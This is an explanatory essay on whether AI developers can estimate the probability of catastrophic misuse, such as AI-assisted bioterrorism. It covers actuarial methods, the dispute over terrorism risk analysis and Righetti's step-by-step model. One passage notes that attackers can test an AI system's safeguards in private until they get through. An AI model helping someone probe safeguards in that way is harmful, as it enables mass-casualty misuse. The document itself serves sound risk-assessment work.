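# Can Firms Put a Number on Catastrophic AI Misuse?

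## How firms calculate ordinary losses

Catastrophic AI misuse occurs when someone deliberately causes mass death, or losses of tens of billions of dollars or more, with the help of an AI system. The usual example is a biological attack. A company that builds advanced AI systems (a developer) has to decide how much to spend on preventing such misuse, and sometimes whether to release a system at all. Both decisions would be easier if the developer knew how likely an attack is in a given year and how much more likely the system makes it.

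Banks can predict fairly well what fraud will cost them next year, and car insurers can do the same for crashes. They use the actuarial method, which means estimating future losses from the frequency and size of many past losses of the same kind. Whether this method can also work for catastrophic AI misuse depends on why it works for fraud and crashes.

### Frequency, size and pooling

A firm calculates its expected loss for a year by multiplying the number of losses it expects by the average size of a loss. Actuaries call the number frequency and the size severity.

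*Risk and Insurance* (Anderson and Brown, 2005), an introductory text for trainee actuaries, gives the example of a car owner who has a 20% chance of one accident in a year and no chance of two. If the accident happens, there is a 50% chance that it costs 500, a 40% chance that it costs 5,000, and a 10% chance that it costs 15,000 (a replacement car). The average accident therefore costs 3,750. Multiplying this by the 20% chance of an accident gives the owner's expected loss for the year, which is 750.

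No owner pays exactly 750 in a year. The bill is zero in four years out of five, and 15,000 in a bad year. The standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes typically stray from the average, is 2,442, more than three times the expected loss. The average is therefore a poor guide to what one owner will pay next year.

If one insurer covers 100 such owners, its expected loss is 100 times larger, at 75,000. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of owners, so it reaches 24,418, about a third of the expected loss. With 10,000 owners, it would be about 3% of the expected loss. This is called pooling, and it makes the insurer's total loss fairly predictable even though each owner's loss is uncertain. Pooling depends on the losses being reasonably independent of one another. Anderson and Brown give the example of an insurer that would decline to cover all the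 shops in one area against fire, because one fire could spread to all of them.

Stated generally, a firm's total loss is a random number of losses, each of random size. If N is the number and X the size of a single loss, and if the two are independent, then the total S has these properties, which OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* sets out:

- mean of S = E(N) × E(X)
- variance of S = E(N) × Var(X) + E(X)² × Var(N)

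The first line repeats the earlier multiplication. In the second, the left-hand term comes from not knowing how big each loss will be, and the right-hand term comes from not knowing how many losses there will be.

The method is easiest to apply to losses like payment fraud. If a firm handles 10 million payments a year and 0.1% of them are fraudulent, it should expect 10,000 cases. If the cases are independent, the count will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 100 (the square root of 10,000), or 1%. The 0.1% rate is a round number chosen for illustration. For cards from the European Economic Area, the true rate is closer to 0.015% of payments, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. At that rate, the same firm would expect 1,500 cases, with a standard deviation of about 39, which is still under 3%.

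### How many cases are enough

Actuaries have a standard way to calculate how many past cases a firm needs before it can trust its own record, which Mahler and Dean (2001) derive in *Credibility*. The first step is to choose a target for accuracy. A common target is for the observed number of claims to fall within 5% of the true expected number 90% of the time.

If claims arrive independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. Call the expected number of claims n, so that the standard deviation is √n. For a bell-shaped curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The target is met exactly when 5% of n equals 1.645 standard deviations:

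0.05 × n = 1.645 × √n, so √n = 1.645 / 0.05 = 32.9, and n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082.

So a firm needs about 1,082 claims. A much looser target, to be within 30% of the truth four times in five, still takes 18. These figures are only for estimating how often losses occur. Estimating total losses takes more claims, because the size of each loss also varies. If the standard deviation of a single loss is three times the average loss, which is not unusual, the 1,082 claims rise tenfold to about 10,820.

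A firm with fewer cases than the standard doesn't throw them away. It mixes them with whatever else it knows:

estimate = Z × (own record) + (1 − Z) × (other information)

Z is the weight on the firm's own record, and below the full standard it equals the square root of the number of claims divided by 1,082. With 100 claims the weight is about 30%, and with three it is 5%. With no claims the weight is zero, and the whole estimate rests on "other information", such as the rate for a larger group that the actuary considers similar. A long record without claims is some evidence of a low rate, but this formula doesn't take it into account. For catastrophic misuse, the formula therefore still produces an estimate, but one based entirely on other information that somebody has to supply by judgement.

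### Fraud is deliberate too

The method works for accidents and for at least some crimes. Banks measure fraud very well, even though a fraudster is an adaptive adversary, meaning an attacker who observes defences and changes plan in response.

The British figures are good enough to show the adaptation happening. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks and finance firms, counts 4.06 million cases in 2025, each one a card or account that lost money. Chance alone would move a count of that size by about 2,000, or 0.05%, from year to year. The count rose about 24% in 2024 and 11% in 2025. Nearly all of that growth came from a change in the underlying rate, so changes in the rate matter much more to a real bank than the 1% in the payments example.

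After banks introduced one-time passcodes for online purchases, fraudsters began talking victims into revealing the codes. The average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases has more than doubled since 2016. Scams that trick people into redirecting a genuine payment declined, and fake investments and fake romances replaced them.

Yet total yearly losses hardly changed from 2020 to 2025, staying between £1.17 billion and £1.31 billion. A forecast that each year's losses would equal the previous year's would never have been off by more than about 9%. The EBA (2025) reports similar stability across Europe, where fraud stayed near 0.002% of the value of all payments from 2022 to 2024, even as criminals turned to manipulating payers, a shift the report stresses.

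Banks can do this because there are many small cases and most come to light quickly. When fraudsters change their methods, thousands of new cases show the change within months, and the bank corrects its estimate at a cost it can bear. Some investment and romance scams, however, surface only after years, as UK Finance points out, so part of the 2025 count belongs to earlier years.

The average loss is harder to estimate when losses vary enormously in size, even with plenty of cases. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) examines 994 publicly reported losses involving computer systems, from hacking to staff manipulating records. The median loss was $1.9 million, but a few very large losses raised the mean to $40.5 million. The largest, a money-laundering case at the Bank of China, was recorded in the data as $13.3 billion. It makes up a third of the total, and without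 it the mean falls to about $27 million. So a researcher with nearly a thousand cases, close to the classical standard for frequency, can still be very unsure of the average loss, because it depends on whether the sample includes one rare event.

Rare, very large losses are manageable up to a point when no one intends them. Earthquakes, for example, are rare and enormous, but they don't adapt to exploit gaps in building codes. Catastrophic misuse is rare, extremely large and intentional. Attackers can adapt, and there are no frequent small cases that would reveal the change. If the true rate of some kind of attack doubled from one a century to one every fifty years, the next decade would most likely pass without such an attack either way, so the first clear sign that an estimate was too low might be a catastrophe.

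### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers have a checklist for when the method applies, which Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. It is still the usual starting point for judging a new kind of risk. Biener and colleagues list nine criteria. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces them to six, which are adequate for comparing payment fraud with catastrophic misuse.

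| Condition | Payment fraud | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Losses occur at random | Roughly: single cases look random, though rates drift | Strained: an attacker picks the time, target and method |
| Insurers can assess probability and size | Yes: millions of cases a year | Severely strained: few or no past losses of the same kind |
| Losses are independent | Mostly, though one data breach can expose many cards | Severely strained: one epidemic would reach a great many policyholders |
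| The maximum loss has a bound | Yes | Severely strained: the loss could exceed what insurers hold |
| The premium suits both sides | Yes | Doubtful, since it depends on the conditions above |
| No intentional act or moral hazard by the policyholder | Manageable: the thief is a stranger to the bank | Partly strained: the attacker is usually a stranger, but the developer controls its own safeguards |

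Insurers cover some deliberate harm, such as theft, so the last row does not rule out all of it. They avoid paying for losses that the policyholder causes or could easily have prevented. Moral hazard is their name for the carelessness that insurance can encourage. A terrorist who misuses an AI system does not act on the developer's behalf, just as a burglar does not act on the homeowner's. The moral hazard lies with the developer, which might spend less on safeguards once somebody else is paying for the damage, and an insurer would struggle to check whether it had.

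A premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and a safety margin in case the estimate is wrong. When the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, the margin is far larger than the other two parts combined, and the buyer may reasonably decide not to buy the insurance.

But a risk can be insurable without being measurable. An insurer can cover a risk whose worst case nobody understands by capping the payout, which limits the insurer's own loss. Someone else still bears the losses above the cap. The first three conditions bear most directly on whether anyone can estimate the risk, and the other three have more to do with whether a private market will insure it. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, for instance, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect insurance for the largest AI risks to need purpose-built institutions, much as terrorism cover has needed state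 support in several countries.

### Two ideas of probability

Much of the later disagreement comes down to what a probability is supposed to be.

The American economist Frank Knight made the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He reserved the word "risk" for cases where people can work out the chances, either by calculation, as with dice, or by counting many similar cases. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them do, so the maker can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost of business. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike any others to be grouped and counted. Payment fraud is mostly risk in this sense. A biological attack with AI help looks a lot like uncertainty, so someone who follows Knight will suspect that any percentage put on it has no real basis.

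A few years later the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, and then the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, proposed instead that a probability is a person's degree of belief, which their willingness to bet reveals. Someone who would pay up to 20 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow gives rain a probability of 20%. A person's probabilities have to be consistent with one another, or an opponent could offer a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens. But assigning a probability doesn't require a record of past cases, so a one-off event can have one.

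Treating probability as a degree of belief makes it much easier to produce a number but does little to make that number reliable. Suppose two specialists consider an attack that would cost $50 billion. One puts the yearly chance at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 100,000, and each estimate can be consistent with that specialist's other beliefs. The expected yearly losses are $500 million and $500,000, so a developer setting a safety budget would get very different advice from the two specialists. A follower of Knight would say the gap shows there was nothing to measure, while a follower of Ramsey would say it shows how thin the evidence is and ask what further evidence should bring the estimates closer together.

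Actuaries have always combined judgement with data. The credibility formula includes a term for "other information", and Mahler and Dean acknowledge that choosing the credibility standard also involves judgement. Fraud data soon outweigh the actuary's initial belief. An estimate of losses from catastrophic misuse, however, depends almost entirely on that belief, so it matters a great deal where the belief came from and whether anything could correct it.

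### Three positions and two questions

Views on catastrophic misuse fall roughly into three groups. Some people think its probability can't be estimated at all, because attackers adapt and there is no series of past cases to correct a bad guess. Others think it can be estimated with patient work, by dividing an attack into steps, estimating the chance of each step from whatever evidence is relevant, and combining the results. A third group wants firms to set limits on capabilities, committing in advance to stronger safeguards once a system shows certain dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone can say how probable an attack is.

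The argument also tends to conflate whether anybody could estimate the risk, given all the evidence held by governments, scientists and companies, with whether one developer could do so alone. The answers may well differ, as they do even for fraud. No single British bank could have counted all 4.06 million cases from its own accounts, and the national figure exists because UK Finance's members report to a common body.

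For a developer, the natural quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task compared with the tools available without it. If 2 in 100 people who tried a task would succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 3 in 100 would succeed with the AI system as well, the uplift is one percentage point. A developer can run trials to help estimate uplift. But to calculate a yearly risk from it, the developer would also need to know how many people are trying, how capable they already are and how much damage a success would do, and most of that information lies outside the company.

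## The case that deliberate catastrophes defeat probability estimates

The debate over whether anyone can put a probability on a catastrophic attack predates concern about AI. Its most detailed round ran from 2006 to 2011, when American risk analysts disagreed over a government attempt to estimate the risk of bioterrorism. The critics were risk specialists who accepted modelling attacks but objected to treating an attacker's choices as if they were equipment failures.

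Engineers already estimate the risk of a reactor accident step by step, a method they call probabilistic risk assessment. If an operator needs a pump once a year, the pump fails one time in 100, and its backup fails one time in 50, both will fail together about once in 5,000 years. Analysts who carried the method over to terrorism usually wrote it as a product of three terms:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds if tried × consequences of success

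With a 2% yearly chance of an attempt, a 10% chance of success and damage of $50 billion, the expected yearly loss is $100 million.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that applying probabilistic risk assessment to terrorism is unjustified in general. The first two terms depend on decisions by people who gather information before they act, and some of that information may come from the defender's own analysis.

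### Estimates that change the attack

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and a terrorist group gets hold of the ranking. The group skips the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, skips the bottom two because they look too hard, and carries out the third. The group's use of the ranking has made it wrong, since the two attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero.

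A less confident group might trust the experts and attempt whichever attack the experts rate most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack is then the one that happens, whichever it is, and Brown and Cox point out that a random number generator would have done as well as the experts. The experts could have reasoned identically in both cases. The cases differ in how the group decides, which the three-term formula leaves out.

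This can happen without a leaked document, because defences are often visible. Brown and Cox describe two attack plans, A and B, which could be attacks on two port cities. Plan A has a 30% chance of succeeding and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an unprotected city kills a million people. The defender can either protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 in either city.

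B looks like the likelier target, so the defender protects B. Suppose the attackers can see the defences and want to kill as many people as possible (in the original example, they care only about succeeding). Striking B would kill an expected 60,000 people (60% of 100,000), while striking A would kill an expected 300,000 (30% of a million), so they strike A. The defender's forecast was reasonable until the defender acted on it, but acting on it makes it wrong every time.

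Brown and Cox (2011) make this point in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, where they write that an estimate can be "strictly less accurate than a purely random guess". Guessing the city by coin toss would be right half the time. But their claim holds only if the attackers use the estimate to decide where to strike. A coin toss would do just as badly if the defender tossed the coin in public and fortified the city it picked out. An estimate that stays secret and leads to no visible change in the defences can't defeat itself in this way.

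### What attackers know and analysts don't

Secrecy doesn't help with the next problem. If the attackers in the two-port example care only about succeeding and ignore the defences, they should choose B, given what everybody knows at the outset. If they can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 60% chance they learn that it would and go ahead, and a 40% chance they learn that it wouldn't and switch to A, which succeeds 30% of the time.

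Protecting B alone saves 900,000 lives in the 60% of cases where B goes ahead, or 540,000 on average. Splitting the protection saves 800,000 lives whenever either attack would have succeeded, which has a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, so it saves 576,000 on average. Without the attackers' research, protecting B would have been the better choice, saving an average of 540,000 lives compared with 480,000 for splitting. The defender's figures of 30% and 60% were correct but still led to the wrong decision, because the attackers acted on something they learned later.

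Research also makes attackers more dangerous. In this example it raises their chance of success from 60% to 72%, and the gain grows quickly with the number of options. If there are ten routes to the same goal, each with an independent 10% chance of being workable, an attacker who can check them all in private before acting succeeds 65% of the time, compared with 10% for one who picks blindly. An analyst who gives every route its correct 10% but treats the choice among them as random will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than six.

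Attackers' patience matters for much the same reason. If conditions vary from day to day, attackers who wait for a good day will attack less often, but a larger share of their attacks will succeed. An analyst can therefore learn little from a success rate without knowing how long the attackers are prepared to wait.

Even a long record of past attacks can mislead, since the attackers' own choices shaped it. Brown and Cox invent some data to show how:

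| | Type 1 attacks that succeeded | Type 2 attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who has only the bottom row will conclude that type 1 attacks are four times as likely to succeed, and will strengthen the defences against them. But both groups succeed about twice as often with type 2. Type 1 looks more dangerous only because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If the new defences push elite attackers towards type 2, their success rate nearly doubles. The numbers are contrived, because elite attackers who knew them would presumably have switched already, unless type 2 cost more or did less damage. But real success rates also depend on both how easy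 an attack is and who has attempted it.

### The government's attempt

Brown had already seen the method applied to a real problem, having served on the committee that reviewed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed that assessment in 2006, after a 2004 presidential directive required it to assess biological threats regularly.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the assessment, in which a contractor ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of their deliberate release. The analysts used event trees, diagrams that start from one event, here a group's decision to attack, and branch at each later step, with a probability on every branch. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported 17 steps for each agent. Dozens of biological weapons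 experts supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' choices, such as which target to pick. Computer models of disease then estimated the harm at the end of each path.

DHS had asked the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, for an independent review. In its 2008 report, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the Council's committee objected above all that the analysts had modelled deliberate decisions as random events. In their model, the probability that terrorists would choose a course of action did not depend on how much damage it would do. If the government stockpiled a vaccine against one agent, for instance, nothing in the tree would shift the attackers towards another.

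The committee also had more ordinary complaints. The disease models were so detailed that they needed inputs nobody had data for, so they looked more precise than they were. The National Academies also list mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. The committee thought the final rankings were probably "biased or skewed by a magnitude that cannot be assessed".

It told DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had fixed these faults, and not to extend the method in its current form to chemical or radioactive threats. It called for an independent panel to oversee the repairs. It also recommended adding models in which terrorists are intelligent adversaries who try to achieve as much as they can, though it did not ask the department to give up event trees.

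In their commentary, Parnell and colleagues, all committee members, drew an analogy with the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts using the department's method beforehand would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of aircraft as the weapon. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the number of deaths, would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than it seems, because any very specific plot has a tiny probability in advance when so many are possible, and an analyst who adds up all the branches can still reach a large total. A better objection, illustrated by the ten-route example, is that terrorists search for a plan that works instead of drawing one at random.

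DHS replied that most of the committee's conclusions were actionable and that it had already carried out several. It read the committee's interim report as finding the method "adequate but incomplete", but that description is hard to reconcile with the final report's advice.

### Nuclear terrorism as a "virtual risk"

The committee thought better models would help. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) doubt that any model can produce a meaningful probability when evidence is scarce enough.

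According to Downes and Hobbs, a careful analyst estimates the chance of something that has never happened by comparing it with events that are similar in some respect and have known frequencies. Nuclear terrorism has hardly any such events. Downes and Hobbs call the distance between the available data and the event a "knowledge gap". The gap comes from the event itself, so training analysts to handle probabilities better does not close it. For cases where the gap is too wide, they borrow the term "virtual risk" from the risk scholar John Adams, and they give an invasion by hostile aliens as an example. Conventional terrorism is not a virtual risk, since analysts have large datasets for it.

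Downes and Hobbs report yearly probabilities of nuclear terrorism that span nine orders of magnitude, from one in three billion, which they attribute to the political scientist John Mueller, to more than one in two, which they attribute to Graham Allison of Harvard. Some of this spread comes from comparing unlike quantities. Allison's estimate was for the decade ahead, which makes it roughly 7% a year, and Mueller's was for a single group's attempt.

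Mueller imagined a group that had to clear 20 hurdles with a one-in-three chance at each. Multiplying those chances gives about one in 3.5 billion. If the chance at each hurdle were one in two, the result would be about one in a million, which is more than three thousand times higher. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell one in three from one in two at every hurdle.

A more careful model by Matthew Bunn, another nuclear security scholar, put the chance of an attack at 29% over ten years, or a little over 3% a year. One input was a 20% chance that a group would succeed in one particular way of acquiring nuclear material. Bunn acknowledged that the record behind that input consisted of two groups, neither of which had succeeded.

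Downes and Hobbs also consider these trees circular. To estimate how likely a group is to take a given step, an expert has to understand the group's whole plan, including what it wants and what it thinks the obstacles are. But the analyst built the model to discover that plan. Downes and Hobbs agree with the National Research Council that probabilities of terrorists' choices should be outputs of a model, not inputs.

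However, large disagreements don't show that every estimate is worthless, because some of the people disagreeing may have better reasons than others. The knowledge gap is also a matter of degree, and the point at which a risk becomes "virtual" is a judgement. The National Academies took a more moderate view in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), that quantitative and qualitative methods can both help assess specific components of these risks. Downes and Hobbs still see a use for models, because building one forces analysts to write down their assumptions, so they can find where they disagree and do research there.

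### The defence of expert probabilities

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues answered the committee most directly in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They accept that terrorists adapt and that the probability of an attack is the hardest of the three terms to estimate. They defend expert probabilities as one tool among several and argue that no single model can cover the whole problem.

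They also argue that without numbers, governments rely on words, which they often misunderstand. In 1951, American intelligence officers wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, told the State Department that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues what they had meant when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The story is a good argument for writing down numbers, since the words had hidden a serious disagreement, but it gives no reason to think that any of the numbers was accurate.

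Ezell and colleagues also think experts can compare attacks more easily than they can give absolute probabilities. An expert who can't say how likely a nuclear attack is in the next ten years may still say with some confidence that a cruder radiological attack is more likely. Such comparisons help a government rank threats, but they help much less in calculating an expected yearly loss, which requires absolute probabilities.

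Ezell and colleagues respond to the problem of adaptation by making every probability conditional. The analyst estimates the risk given today's defences and what is known about terrorists' present intentions, then estimates it again when the defences change. They see "no fundamental difference" between this and the way engineers condition their estimates, a claim that Brown and Cox specifically criticise. In the port example, the analyst would raise the probability of an attack on A once B had protection. This works if the analyst calculates the revised probabilities for each possible defence before choosing one, but a revision made after the money has gone to B comes too late. Ezell and colleagues also concede that it is nearly impossible to know whether terrorists have noticed a new defence and changed their plans because of it, so they would often show decision-makers the original estimate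 alongside the revised one.

The dispute became bad-tempered in 2011. Ezell complained in a letter to the journal, which Brown and Cox quote in their reply, that "simple toy examples" didn't show whether their methods would work at full scale. He also called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider what they don't know, and that a single counterexample can disprove a general claim.

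They were right about the logic, but a counterexample can't show how often or how badly a method goes wrong in practice. In their research example, the wrong choice saves about 6% fewer lives than the right one. However, they also pointed out that nobody had shown the three-term formula producing better results than chance, and it is reasonable to expect a method's users to show that.

The two sides also disagreed about how well experts forecast. Brown and Cox had cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting to claim that expert judgements about what other countries and leaders will do tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, a Pentagon project to forecast conflicts, whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox replied by quoting an evaluation of the system, whose author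 reported that very simple models relying largely on past events came close to those standards but missed every new outbreak of conflict and every ending. Forecasting from past events works well for British fraud losses, but for a catastrophe that has not yet happened, a forecast of "none" every year will be right until the year it happens.

### Modelling the attacker's decision

In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009) proposed changing the disputed part of the event tree by replacing the chance nodes, which give probabilities for what terrorists will choose, with decision nodes. They assume that the terrorists choose whatever serves their aims best. In the resulting defender-attacker-defender model, the defender invests in protection, the attacker sees this and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already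 in place.

The National Academies describe a version in which the defender chooses d, the attacker a, and the defender's emergency response is m. Written as one expression, the defender is looking for:

minimum over d of [ maximum over a of ( minimum over m of ( damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m) ) ) ]

The two ports are a simplified example of the calculation. Each entry in the table is a plan's chance of success multiplied by the deaths it would cause under one of the defences. The death figures already account for emergency response.

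| Defence | Expected deaths if attackers choose A | Expected deaths if attackers choose B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 30,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Protect B heavily | 300,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 60,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

Suppose an expert gives a 90% chance that the attackers choose B, and the analyst enters it in an event tree as a fixed number. Protecting B then has an expected toll of 0.9 × 60,000 + 0.1 × 300,000 = 84,000, against 114,000 for protecting both cities, so the analyst recommends protecting B. Attackers who can see the defences then choose A, and the true expected toll is 300,000, more than three times the estimate. A defender who compares the worst cases protects both cities. In Newswise's *risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009), Parnell said more generally that treating adversaries' decisions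 as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them.

However, protecting both cities doubles the expected toll from 60,000 to 120,000 if the attackers were always going to strike B, perhaps for symbolic reasons. The method requires the defender to assume that the attackers see the defences, calculate well and want the outcome the defender most fears. The committee acknowledged that this assumption was very conservative and considered it good management.

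The method removes only the probabilities assigned to attackers' choices. Its table still depends on the 30% and 60% chances of success. The researchers quoted in Newswise also see a role for probabilistic risk assessment in judging attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of an attack.

A compromise called adversarial risk analysis also uses probabilities, but derives them from a model of the attacker. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that does not assume both sides know the same things. In the research example, a defender could assign a probability q that the attackers can check plan B in advance. Protecting B then has an expected toll of 60,000 + 120,000q and protecting both has one of 120,000 + 24,000q, so protecting both is better once q is above 62.5%.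 The defender now has to guess what the attackers can find out instead of which city they will choose.

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation over putting a single value on q. The defender lists all the probabilities consistent with what it knows and chooses the action whose worst expected loss is smallest. If q could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst expected toll is 180,000 for protecting only B and 144,000 for protecting both, so the defender protects both.

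### How far the argument reaches

Most of these objections apply only to event trees in which the attackers' choices have fixed probabilities. An analyst can instead let those choices depend on the defences and on what the attackers might learn, and Brown and Cox say this is possible. Analysts can also partly solve the problem of self-defeating estimates by keeping them secret or by working out how attackers would respond before publishing them.

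Private knowledge is harder to deal with because catastrophic attacks provide almost no feedback on probability estimates, so a good estimate is hard to tell from a bad one. Brown and Cox go further and maintain that analysts cannot produce valid probabilities for actions that depend on knowledge the analysts lack. That claim is too strong as stated, since weather forecasters give useful probabilities of rain without knowing the state of every parcel of air. But forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred days they know whether rain follows about 30% of their 30% forecasts.

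Every method also has trouble estimating how often people will attempt an attack. In the port examples, an attack is certain and the defender only has to work out where it will happen. The National Academies advised DHS to delete the stage of its tree that estimated how often terrorist groups would start an attack. Leaving out this frequency may do little harm when ranking 28 agents, because a factor common to all of them cancels out, but it is needed to estimate how many catastrophes to expect in a year.

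An AI developer wants to estimate the total harm from everyone who might misuse its system, and doesn't have to choose between targets such as ports. This considerably weakens the objection that attackers switch targets, because switching affects a total less. Downes and Hobbs cite research on the metal detectors that airports installed against hijackers. Hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which killed about as many civilians. A forecast of total deaths might have done reasonably well even though a forecast of hijackings would have been badly wrong. British fraud losses followed a similar pattern when criminals changed their methods. But adding up attackers steadies the total only if there are many of them. If a few capable groups account for most of the danger, the total depends on what those groups decide to do.

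The other objections also apply to AI developers, in a different form. A developer chooses where to put its safeguards, and anyone using the system can see some of what it refuses. People who can test those safeguards in private before acting are like the attackers with ten routes, so the safeguards' failure rate on a typical attempt may be much lower than the rate at which a determined person eventually gets through. The developer's records of past misuse have the same weakness as the bottom row of the elite-and-ordinary table. They may mostly cover amateurs, whose low success rate is weak evidence about experts. Some attackers will also move to another company's system, which lowers the developer's own figure without reducing the overall risk.

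Publishing an estimate of the total risk could also change that risk, although there is no obvious way to tell by how much. If a developer announced that its system gave substantial help with some kind of attack, the news might attract people who would not otherwise have tried, while an announcement of strong safeguards might deter others.

Robust optimisation helps a developer less than it helps the defender of two ports, who has a short list of cases and can work through them all. A developer would have to decide which estimates of the yearly chance of catastrophe are plausible enough to include. In the earlier example with two specialists, a developer preparing for the worst case would have to accept the higher estimate, 1 in 100, and its expected loss of $500 million a year. If a third specialist said 1 in 10, the expected loss would rise to $5 billion a year, unless the developer had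 a reason to leave that estimate out.

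## The case for estimating misuse step by step

If three specialists put the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, a developer can't do much with those figures until it knows how the specialists reached them. If each specialist writes down how many people might try, what share would succeed and how many people would die, they may find they disagree only about how many would try. The developer then knows what to research. Even Downes and Hobbs, who doubt the final number, accept this use of models.

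Splitting an attack into stages also lets analysts use evidence about individual stages, even though the full attack has never happened. For example, governments count how many people take biology degrees, and researchers have data on natural epidemics since 1600.

Supporters of this approach don't claim that its estimates are as precise as an insurer's. Righetti (2025) applies it to biological attacks in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* and gives ranges whose upper ends are often a hundred times their lower ends. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they publish largely so that other experts can say which ones they dispute.

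### Righetti's six factors

Righetti, who works at the AI policy non-profit GovAI, set out to convert the result of a test on an AI system into a yearly risk. The risk model covers only epidemics that one person or a group of up to five starts on purpose, without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic here means one that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The total risk from biological misuse would be higher, because the model excludes states and larger groups.

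The model multiplies six factors:

deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

The first four differ between people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
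|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

For all three groups, a released virus has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average.

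The head counts have the best evidence. American universities award about 2,600 relevant PhDs a year. Righetti counts 16 years of graduates rather than the 45 of a full career, because the field used to be smaller and old skills fade. Multiplying by the 60% who could afford to try, and by 3.5 to scale from the United States to the world, gives about 87,000. Righetti rounds this to 100,000, then raises it to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

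Laboratory success depends on how long people keep trying. Of those prepared to spend a month, Righetti estimates that 32% would last three months, 16% would last six and 8% would last a year. Righetti also draws on a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, who are forecasters with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Counting each person at the last of these marks they reach gives:

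16% × 0.8% + 8% × 3.5% + 8% × 7% ≈ 1%

More than half of that 1% comes from the few people who would last a year. Most would-be attackers would give up within months, so an AI system would have to speed up the work a great deal to make a large difference. The survey answers varied by several orders of magnitude, and Righetti's range for the 1% runs from 0.1% to 4%.

The estimate of operational success accounts for what could go wrong outside a well-run laboratory, including arrest. There are no direct data, so Righetti uses reference classes, sets of past events similar enough to supply a rate. Individuals who sought unconventional weapons obtained them in 21 of 82 recorded cases, or 26%. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 elaborate heists, or 78%. Of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War, two injured their target, or 6%. Righetti treats the heists as an upper bound and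 the presidential plots as a lower one, but choosing a figure between them is mostly a matter of judgement.

The report is also inconsistent here. Its text gives 50% for the people who matter, its parameter table gives 65% and 26%, and its summary table labels nearly the same figures as the chance of getting caught. The table figures must be success rates, at least for the PhDs, because their number falls from 33,000 to 22,000 at this stage.

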